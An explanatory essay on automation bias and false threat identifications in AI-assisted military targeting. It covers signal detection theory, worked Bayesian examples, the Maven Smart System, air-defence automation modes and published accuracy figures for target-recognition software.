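# Automation Bias and False Threats in AI-Assisted Targeting

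## The steps of a targeting decision and the place of the machine

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits. It is now a practical worry for armed forces, which use software to search sensor data for possible threats and usually ask a person to approve or reject what the software flags. The main concern here is false threats, errors in which the software marks something harmless as hostile and the person agrees.

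Suppose a drone films a farmer's pickup truck on a road, and software draws a box around the truck and labels it hostile. An officer watching the screen has a few seconds or minutes to decide whether to agree. Whether the officer notices the mistake depends partly on what other evidence is available and partly on how much the officer has come to trust the software.

### From detecting an object to approving a strike

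The label "hostile" combines several judgements. The first is detection, which picks something out from the background. Recognition then identifies it, for example as a truck or a missile launcher, or as an airliner or a fighter. Next, someone judges hostile intent, that is, whether the people concerned are about to attack, and a commander then approves or refuses the strike. Armed forces divide the process further. American doctrine for fleeting targets, for example, has six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps also often overlap, but these four are enough to show where software comes in.

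Militaries use software mostly for detection and recognition. Developers train computer-vision models on large sets of labelled images to find and classify objects in new footage. An error at this stage can at least be checked in principle, because a second analyst can look at the same frames and see, for example, that a supposed launcher is a water tanker.

No image shows what a driver means to do, so soldiers infer it from behaviour and context, such as the truck's speed, its route, whether it stops when someone signals, and what happened on that road yesterday. Each of those clues could also have an innocent explanation. A driver who speeds up near a checkpoint, for example, may be afraid. A model can therefore correctly identify a truck, and the strike that follows can still kill a farmer. Threat misclassification means labelling a harmless person, vehicle, aircraft or building as hostile,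 and a test of how well a model recognises trucks covers only part of that problem.

Some strikes need no judgement of intent. In war, forces may attack an enemy tank for what it is, even if its crew is asleep. A pickup truck is not a lawful target in itself, so forces must justify striking one by who is in it or what they are doing.

Some software already makes guesses about people as well as objects. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe Lavender, an Israeli database that gives each person a risk score based on phone calls, messaging metadata, social-media connections and changes of address. It flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. The score is an estimate of who someone is, based on past patterns rather than on an observation that the person is about to attack.

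Wood and colleagues want the military debate to drop the word "AI" because it covers systems with such different problems. They separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and both from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human input at the time. Both kinds of software are decision-support systems, which gather data, rank or recommend targets, and leave the decision to a person. Wood and colleagues worry more about nomination software because it lets people offload the decision about who might die, though they grant that an intelligence tool can make the same mistakes. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a map full of boxes marked hostile is close to a list of nominations.

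The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law that binds all states.

Armed forces also set their own standard, positive identification, for how certain they must be before treating something as a lawful target. American rules commonly define it as "reasonable certainty".

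### Time and information

What is feasible depends on how long the decision can wait. For a planned strike on a listed site, such as a bridge or a headquarters, staff may have weeks. They can collect images over many days, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and have a lawyer review the file. In these cases, outdated information is often a greater danger than haste. A building's use can change after an analyst lists it, and a later reviewer may check the file without checking the building.

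A moving target leaves minutes or perhaps hours for a decision. The crew may have no file, only live video and whatever intelligence led the drone there. They must also keep track of the right vehicle when it passes under trees or through traffic.

Automated air defence leaves the least time, and the operator works from a radar track with no picture of the object. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which operate in very similar ways. Operators or software label each track friend, unknown or hostile from such things as its location, its speed, its electronic emissions and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Recognition and intent merge in that label, because "hostile" follows largely from where something is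 and how it flies. Operators can hand over more or less of the work:

| Patriot mode | Aegis counterpart | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Detects the track | Evaluates the track and assigns the label |
| Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Assigns the label; on Aegis, can also remove clutter from the display | No longer has to assign the label |
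| Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Identifies threatening targets | Engages them manually |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Fires on threats that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

In semiautomatic mode, the system fires a missile only if the operator acts, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless somebody stops it. But semiautomatic mode protects a mislabelled airliner only if the operator checks the label before firing.

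### The Maven Smart System

The main example of a decision-support system in current use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the American military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to bring AI to troops. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives a detailed public account of how the system works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

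Maven brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the video and images and mark each possible target on the user's screen with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these detections, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches its effects, all in the same program. Defense One (2026) notes that Maven also cross-references military databases and open sources, so not every target it offers starts from live footage.

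Software detects and recognises, and it helps choose weapons and assess damage. People validate the labels and order the strike. The division of work between them is less clear than it was when it comes to judging intent, because Maven now includes large language models. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns across thousands of detections.

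CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because humans validate its labels, but it cites no test of this. The conclusion holds only if the people validating labels catch errors about as often as analysts working more slowly did. A validation step cannot guarantee that, because a person can approve a label after a glance.

According to the same account, about 20 people using Maven in exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. Scrutiny may have fallen by less than this hundredfold cut in staff. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that before such tools people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that split applied to the whole Iraq cell, its 2,000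 members did as much analysis as about 60 people working on analysis full-time, and 20 people who did nothing else would do a third as much. This estimate is rough because it rests on a remark in an interview, and it doesn't show whether the 20 made more mistakes.

Maven had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

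Allies are also buying Palantir's Maven. NATO completed its purchase in March 2025, according to the defence intelligence publisher Janes. Poland followed in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Polish contract covers every service branch and is worth about $300 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

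*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, so many of the 100,000 may never see a target. A daily count of strikes also does not measure how long anyone looked at each one, because staff can vet fixed sites long before a war begins. Rapid adoption does put pressure on training. The official who leads the U.S. Army's training plan for Maven has said that the system is being fielded so fast that instruction must follow as quickly as possible.

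### Names for misplaced trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the officer approves the strike on the farmer's truck. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as an enemy launcher with no box drawn around it. Omissions can also endanger civilians, as when the software fails to mark a clinic next to a target and the person assumes from the unmarked map that no civilian sites are nearby.

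The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the mid-1990s, in work on highly automated flight decks. It described pilots who relied on the computer's cues instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves. Aviation investigators used the older term "complacency" in the 1970s for crews who stopped monitoring a system that normally worked, and Raja Parasuraman and colleagues brought complacency into laboratory research in 1993.

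Researchers still disagree about whether complacency is separate from automation bias. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers stress that the two arise from different mental processes and situations, while others see a shared failure of attention and decision-making. They treat the words as interchangeable. Reserving "complacency" for poor monitoring is still useful, because an officer can examine a picture closely and nevertheless give the machine's label too much weight. Their review covers 35 experimental or quantitative studies, mostly from civilian fields such as health care. It included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it is better evidence about what makes the bias worse than about how common it is.

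Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants, or less than the same advice from a person. The term came later and from outside aviation. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err tended to abandon it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster.

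Neither error comes only from the individual user. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system, and the organisation's training and rules.

The decision threshold is how much evidence a person or machine needs before classifying an object as a threat. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the system flags. If it observes 1,000 harmless trucks and flags 20, the rate is 2 per cent, regardless of how many real threats it detects or misses. The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are real threats, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged objects that are real threats. Researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when the machine gives an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when it does not.

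### Why the evidence may disagree

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are hard to observe because both depend on how reliable the machine is. Suppose an officer approves 95 of every 100 targets that software recommends. If those 95 are real threats and the other five are not, the officer has judged perfectly. If only 60 of the 100 are real, at least 35 of the approvals are mistakes. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it means little without the machine's accuracy rate, which outsiders rarely know in wartime.

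Each kind of evidence gets around this difficulty but has its own limits. Theoretical work can show what follows from a given error rate, but the rate itself must come from other evidence. Tests of recognition software measure error rates on images whose true content the testers know, with no person in the loop. In experiments on people, with and without aids, researchers can set the machine's reliability and count how often participants follow bad advice. However, the participants face no enemy, and nobody dies if they are wrong. Trials of training have the same weakness, and it is also uncertain whether what participants learn lasts.

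Accident investigations reconstruct decisions made under real stress, sometimes second by second. Because they start from a disaster, they include few cases where an operator overruled a wrong label and no accident followed. Reports from recent wars are the closest to current practice but the hardest to check, since they often rely on anonymous insiders or on officials arguing for a position.

In recent experiments, cadets and soldiers either trusted algorithms roughly in line with their reliability or distrusted them, while accounts from operations describe officers who defer to the machine. Both findings could be correct, because a cadet with one recommendation and time to consider it is in a different position from an officer with hundreds to clear in a unit that rewards speed. The accounts from operations may also exaggerate how common deference is, because an officer who rejects a bad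 recommendation seldom makes the news.

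## How machine errors and human trust combine: the theory

To judge whether an officer trusts a machine too much, we need to know how much trust the machine deserves. Signal detection theory offers a way to work this out. Researchers developed it in the 1940s for decisions based on noisy evidence, and later applied it to people reading dental X-rays and inspecting factory goods. The theory separates two properties that the word "accurate" does not distinguish: how well a detector, whether software or a person, tells threats from harmless objects, and how much evidence it requires before flagging something as a threat.

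### Sensitivity and threshold

Every decision about whether to flag a vehicle as hostile has one of four outcomes. Flagging a hostile vehicle is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a harmless vehicle is a false alarm, and not flagging it is a correct rejection.

Suppose the detector gives each vehicle one score for how hostile it looks. Hostile vehicles score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some water tankers look like launchers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the score doesn't help tell hostile vehicles from harmless ones. The detector flags any vehicle whose score exceeds its decision threshold.

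Moving the threshold changes hits and false alarms together. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a detector of fixed sensitivity can miss less only by raising more false alarms. A developer's claim that software catches 99 per cent of launchers is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know how many tankers it mistakes for launchers. Reducing both errors at once takes better evidence, such as a sharper image or a longer look.

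The best place for the threshold depends on how common threats are and what each outcome is worth. Call the base rate p. For any score, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often that score occurs among hostile vehicles than among harmless ones. If the vehicle is hostile, flagging it gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, flagging it incurs the cost of a false alarm and forgoes the value of a correct rejection. Weighting these by p and 1 − p and setting them equal gives the optimal threshold, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, write in an equivalent form:

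likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × ((value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss))

If 2 per cent of vehicles are hostile, the first factor is 49. When both kinds of error matter equally, flagging a vehicle makes sense only if its appearance is at least 49 times as typical of hostile vehicles as of harmless ones. If correct decisions carry no value of their own, the threshold drops to 4.9 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and to about 0.5 when it is 100 times as bad. At 0.5, it makes sense to flag even a vehicle that looks twice as typical of the harmless group as of the hostile one.

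Fear of missing a threat increases false alarms from both people and machines. A crew that expects to die if one missile gets through will act on weaker evidence, and a developer who shares that fear will set the software to flag more objects as threats. Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why bodily defences such as anxiety and vomiting so often go off without cause. False alarms are worth accepting when the response does little harm, the missed danger would be catastrophic and the evidence is unclear.

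An analyst can dismiss a mistaken flag in a minute, but a mistaken missile strike does far more harm. A developer can therefore reasonably set a low threshold for flags if the reviewer applies a high one to strikes. The arrangement fails when the reviewer treats a flag as if it had already met the standard for a strike.

Danger itself may also lower people's thresholds, but this is less certain. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants who felt threatened needed less evidence to accept an unwelcome conclusion. But *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that the threat of an electric shock raised the hit rate from 65 to 68 per cent and improved sensitivity, with no detectable change in threshold. The formula describes how a person with given fears should decide, and frightened people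 may decide differently.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, software checks 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them hostile. It flags 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives 18 true flags and 98 false ones. Although the software is 90 per cent accurate on each kind of vehicle, only 15.5 per cent of its flags are right, because harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1.

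The same detector would look excellent in many laboratory experiments. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants inspected products with the help of an alarm of almost identical sensitivity. Half of the products were faulty, so 90 per cent of the alarms were right, and it was sensible to follow nearly all of them. Doing the same on the road in the example would be disastrous, because real threats are much rarer there.

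A human reviewer then checks each vehicle the software flags. A careful reviewer judges independently of the software and accepts 85 per cent of the true flags and 15 per cent of the false ones. A deferential reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the true flags and 70 per cent of the false ones. For comparison, the careful reviewer also works without the software, first on all 1,000 vehicles and then on the 100 that one person might realistically have time to check.

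| Who decides | Vehicles reviewed | Hostile vehicles approved | Harmless vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, every flag accepted | 0 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| Careful reviewer with software | 116 | 15 | 15 | 49% |
| Deferential reviewer with software | 116 | 17 | 69 | 80% |
| Careful reviewer alone, unlimited time | 1,000 | 17 | 147 | 90% |
| Careful reviewer alone, limited time | 100 | 2 | 15 | 90% |

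The software helps the careful reviewer, who finds 15 hostile vehicles instead of 2 with roughly the same amount of looking and approves no more harmless ones than without it.

An aid can reduce the share of approvals that are wrong and still increase the number of people wrongly killed. About 80 per cent of the deferential reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with 90 per cent for the careful reviewer working alone, so an auditor who looked only at rates would conclude that the software had helped. But the number of harmless vehicles approved rises from 15 to 69, because the software draws candidates from ten times as many vehicles.

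### How much a flag should count

Ignoring the software altogether would be irrational. Before any flag, the odds that a given vehicle is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a harmless one (90 per cent against 10). Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, giving 9 to 49, the same 15.5 per cent as before. When the software does not flag a vehicle, the odds fall by a factor of nine, leaving a 1 in 442 chance that it is hostile, so some relaxation is reasonable too.

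Meyer and Kuchar use this to work out how much evidence the reviewer should require from the image. In the example, the reviewer should require one-ninth as much after the software flags something as with no software, and nine times as much when it flags nothing. The size of this adjustment depends only on the software's hit and false alarm rates, not on the reviewer's eyesight or how bad a miss would be.

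They then measure trust by dividing the adjustment people make by the optimal one, with both on a logarithmic scale. A result of 1 means the trust is warranted, above 1 is automation bias, and below 1 is algorithm aversion. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually adjusted too little to useful aids and too much to worthless ones.

The comparison in the table is slightly more complicated, because a careful reviewer whose values stay the same should be stricter without software. An unflagged truck is much less likely to be hostile than a flagged one. On the standard bell-curve version of the theory, a reviewer who applied a threshold nine times as high to 100 vehicles would approve about 1 hostile vehicle and 2 harmless ones. By this comparison, even the careful reviewer approves more harmless vehicles with the software, 15 instead of 2, although the share of approvals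 that are wrong falls from about 64 to 49 per cent.

The same model can separate two causes of the deferential reviewer's errors. If this reviewer could tell the vehicles apart as well as the careful reviewer but demanded less evidence, accepting 95 per cent of the true flags would mean also accepting about a third of the false ones, or 33 harmless vehicles. In the example, they accept 69. The other 36 come from telling the vehicles apart less well, as a reviewer would after glancing at the picture instead of studying it.

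Deference that is rational in this sense does not by itself make a strike permissible. If missing a hostile vehicle is ten times as bad as striking a harmless one, the formula's threshold for striking is a one in eleven chance, or about 9 per cent, that the vehicle is hostile. A flag with no other evidence puts that chance at 15.5 per cent, which is above the threshold. A reviewer who approved every flagged vehicle would therefore be following the formula, but most of the strikes would hit harmless vehicles.

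Such a reviewer may have no false beliefs. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* distinguishes beliefs that the evidence does not support from choices that turn out badly. A reviewer can know that a truck is probably a farmer's and still approve the strike in case it is a threat. The positive identification requirement guards against this by demanding "reasonable certainty", a minimum probability that a commander's fear of missing a threat is not supposed to lower.

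### Mitigation, amplification and shared errors

A person mitigates the machine's errors by rejecting false flags, as the careful reviewer does with 83 of the 98. A person amplifies the errors when a flag leads them to accept a vehicle they would have rejected without it, so that an error they might have caught results in a strike.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes several ways people can amplify a machine's errors. One is anchoring, in which later judgements tend to stay close to a starting point, here the machine's label. Another is authority, since junior staff may copy superiors who readily approve recommendations. The paper also cites an asymmetry of blame, in which operators answer personally for wrongly overriding the machine but can blame it when they accept a bad recommendation.

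An operator who knows that the software makes mistakes may still defer to it for fear of blame. Meyer and Kuchar assume that errors have the same consequences for the operator as for the organisation. If wrongly rejecting a target could end the operator's career and wrongly approving one has no consequences for them, their best threshold for approving a target is lower than the organisation's. Teaching the operator the machine's error rate would not change this, because they may already know it.

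Mitigation also requires the person to make different mistakes from the machine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) models the person and the machine as two imperfectly correlated sources, "because otherwise they would be redundant". The careful reviewer in the example meets this condition by assumption. Real reviewers probably meet it less well, because the software flags harmless vehicles that look hostile, and those vehicles may look hostile to a person for the same reasons.

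This gets worse when the software and the reviewer use the same data. Suppose a database wrongly lists a farmers' cooperative as a military depot, and the software flags vehicles that park there. The reviewer opens the same database, finds the depot and approves. The reviewer would approve every one of these flags, whether or not the vehicle was hostile, so the second check leaves the odds unchanged. A commander who hears that two checks agree may still count the evidence twice. Multiplying the odds by 9 a second time gives 81 to 49, a probability of 62 per cent, when the true figure is still 15.5 per cent. A database error that passed through several checks is central to accounts of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

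Even when only some of the errors are shared, the reviewer approves many more harmless vehicles. If half of the 98 false flags come from the bad database entry, the careful reviewer approves all 49 of those and 15 per cent of the rest, or about 56 harmless vehicles in total. That is close to the deferential reviewer's 69, even though the careful reviewer shows no bias. A phone call to someone who has recently seen the site might help this reviewer, but an instruction to concentrate harder would not.

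An independent second reviewer, by contrast, greatly reduces the number of harmless vehicles approved. If two careful reviewers must both approve and their errors are unrelated, they pass about 13 hostile vehicles and 2 harmless ones. Compared with requiring one approval, this misses 2 more hostile vehicles but spares 13 harmless ones. The second reviewer must assess the evidence, not just read the first one's notes, to achieve this. Research on group decisions has long relied on this kind of independence. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that a majority of independent voters who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* extends the theorem to cases in which false positives and false negatives occur at different rates, as they do here.

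Even an independent partner can add only a limited amount. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an alarm, each with a sensitivity of 1, can reach at most about 1.3 together. If the alarm's sensitivity is 2 instead, the best possible combination is 2.06, so the person adds almost no accuracy and can reduce it by overruling the alarm too often. A person who overtrusts a poor alarm may do worse than with no alarm.

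### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias involves wrongs beyond the extra errors it causes, and that these wrongs depend on what the reviewer did with evidence against the machine. The extra errors would be the only wrong if the reviewer's only job were to reduce errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when someone follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong when someone follows it despite considering that evidence. Suppose a system flags a truck as a threat, but a second camera view shows that it holds hay bales. An officer who approves the strike without opening that view shows the weak form, while one who sees the hay and still approves it shows the strong form. They regard the weak form as negligence, and it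 fits Mosier and Skitka's account of automation as a shortcut that saves effort. The strong form fits a rival account based on excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe it as epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from.

Both forms require contrary evidence that a person in that role could reasonably have recognised. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this requirement to reports about Lavender, the Israeli database of risk scores. They argue that if its operators had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful or malicious use rather than automation bias. That moves the blame from the operator to whoever set the pace. Under a broader definition that counts any unwarranted trust in the machine as automation bias, a rushed operator can still show it, but the commander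 may be responsible.

A sceptic can object that strong automation bias hardly exists. People who doubt their own judgement and know the machine has a good record are sensible to defer to it, and almost nobody follows a machine they are sure is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong automation bias.

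Bayes' rule partly supports the sceptic. Even a perfectly calibrated person will sometimes follow a machine into error, so a bad result does not prove bias. The test for bias is whether deferring did worse than not deferring across all such cases. A split of 38 to 29 is only weak evidence that it did, because a split at least that uneven in that direction would occur by chance about one time in six if deferring helped as often as it hurt.

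Their other reply is stronger. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with few gig workers, but who accepts its score for a gig worker because the system is usually right. In the vehicle example, a flag multiplies the odds by 9 on average, but perhaps by only 2 for a type of truck that was rare in the software's training data. Someone who knows this and still multiplies by 9 is biased, even if they have little trust in their own eyes.

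They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose record they had seen. Among those who judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect, so general self-doubt does not easily explain why participants followed the AI advice.

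Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias, if it exists, is wrong for two reasons apart from its results. The first concerns the operator's autonomy. A radiologist who recognises the signs of cancer but discharges the patient because the software's result was "benign" acts against their own belief. They acknowledge that this argument covers only people who are confident in their belief. For less confident people, they point to a failure to revise trust after repeated errors, and to organisations that demand a long justification for every override, until staff no longer see themselves as entitled to decide.

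The second reason is that someone who approves a killing owes the person targeted a justification based on the facts of that case, and the system's usual accuracy is not a fact about this particular driver. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that a fatal error made through strong automation bias is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the human operator was there to exercise judgement.

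That conclusion is open to doubt. The farmer dies in both cases, and even the deferential reviewer in the example saves 29 harmless vehicles that an autonomous weapon acting on every flag would have destroyed. The duty to judge can also conflict with accuracy, since a person who overrules a much better machine will make more mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check. Elsewhere they allow the operator to follow the machine after weighing the reasons, which eases the conflict but takes time.

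Douer and Meyer measure how far a decision is the person's own by the share of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the machine's output is known. The score is 100 per cent if the person acts independently of the machine and 0 if the machine's output settles what the person will do. In the example, the careful reviewer scores 49 per cent and the deferential one 23 per cent. The score reflects how much the person influences the decision, not how well they decide, so a reviewer who decided each flag by tossing a coin would score 36 per cent. A high score is therefore not evidence of moral judgement, though a score near zero is good evidence that it is absent.

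### The argument from scale

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, thinks the number of targets that software produces when it works is a deeper danger than automation bias. He illustrates this by comparing a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias, and he thinks legal scholars have assumed it too readily.

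The laws of war forbid some attacks but do not require armies to carry out the lawful ones. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, partly from moral or practical restraint and partly because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit on capacity, allowing far greater destruction without any breach of the law. Shereshevsky describes this as a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding.

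His argument concerns lawful targets, but it applies equally to mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 100 human-selected targets were wrong. To keep mistakes at 10 among 18,250 targets, the error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Software that halved the error rate would produce more than 900 mistakes a year.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on what determines the number of strikes. An army that strikes as much as it can will make more errors if the software gives it more targets, but if it stops after destroying a fixed number of enemy vehicles, the software may save lives. Without the software, the careful reviewer in the table would have to examine about 900 vehicles to find 15 hostile ones, and would approve about 130 harmless vehicles in the process. With the software, the reviewer would approve 15 harmless vehicles. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states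 without such software would have held back or struck as widely as their staff could manage.

Scale can also cause deference, so the two dangers are hard to rank. If the software in the example watched 10,000 vehicles, it would raise 1,160 flags, and a reviewer with time for about 100 careful looks could give each flag less than a tenth of the time a careful look takes. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes from the situation and pressure that commanders create by expecting people to keep pace with the software. Nuclear warning involves the first kind, because a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Advocates hope that AI will identify a launch faster and give leaders longer to think. But a false alarm could start a war, so someone must check the output, and checking may use up the time saved. When the pressure comes from commanders, they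 can relieve it by accepting fewer targets.

Shereshevsky suggests restoring restraint by presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed limit, or by allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The limit on civilian harm would do little to protect a farmer whom the software has mislabelled as a target, because his death would not count as civilian harm in the calculation. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would protect him better, since an unknown man in a pickup truck would seldom qualify.

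## Tests of how often recognition systems flag the wrong thing

The worked example used hypothetical software that flags 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Only a few figures are public for real military systems, and most don't separate missed targets from false threats.

### Maven's 60 per cent

The best-known figure is that Maven identifies targets correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Both numbers come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Katrina Manson's 2024 feature for Bloomberg, but later accounts differ. According to the news service Nordot, they are for recognising a tank in various kinds of imagery, and Maven's rate falls to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the same numbers to objects in general and adds that Maven's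 training data emphasised deserts. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and puts Maven's rate below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The tank version is probably closest to what the testers measured, because retellings more often drop details than add them.

"Correctly identify" could mean that Maven labels 60 per cent of real tanks as tanks and misses or mislabels the other 40 per cent. In that case, the figure would not measure how often Maven mistakes a tractor for a tank. The phrase could also mean that 60 per cent of the objects Maven labels as tanks are tanks, and the other 40 per cent of its flags are false. The comparison with soldiers looking at a tank fits the first meaning better, but that meaning leaves the false alarm rate unknown. On the road in the worked example, 55 per cent of the flags would be right if the false alarm rate were 1 per cent,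 but only 11 per cent would be right if it were 10 per cent.

The comparison with people is also less useful than it looks, because analysts may miss the same tanks that Maven does, such as those half-covered in snow.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher accuracy figure of about 80 per cent, a week after combat trials began in December 2017. The difference doesn't mean the software got worse, because the early algorithm had an easier task. It sorted people, vehicles and types of building, and it is easier to tell a vehicle from a building than a tank from other vehicles.

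Any such rate also goes out of date when developers retrain the software. Manson describes one case in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The targeting team gathered more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms overnight and retrained the software on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find things. The low score in snow may date from before or after this work.

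More recent official statements are mostly about speed and procedure. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, told Defense One (2025) that the agency had cut the delay between an object's appearance and its detection by 80 per cent. He partly credited work on the models' accuracy, but a shorter delay does not show how much accuracy improved. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had also accredited two imagery models under formal evaluation criteria, so someone inside the agency has measured how they perform. Military Times still relied on the 2024 figure in March 2026, which suggests that no better-known one had replaced it.

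Secrecy explains much of this. Wood and colleagues had to infer how some military systems probably work from armies' known needs and capabilities. Manson argues that the public cannot judge whether the Pentagon is moving too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

Shelby Pierson, formerly the NGA's director for analysis, is more confident. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), she calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for using it too little. Her claim is mainly about spotting changes in a landscape and tracking objects over time, and she acknowledges that targeting demands more. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two similar tanks of Soviet and Russian design. The detailed labels needed to train software to tell them apart are hard to obtain and keep current.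 Her paper is therefore compatible with the 60 per cent figure, since software can be good at detecting movement and much worse at identifying what moved.

### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The program estimated that it was right 90 percent of the time.

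The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. An officer who believed the program's estimate would put the odds that a label was right at 9 to 1, which is 27 times the actual odds of 1 to 3.

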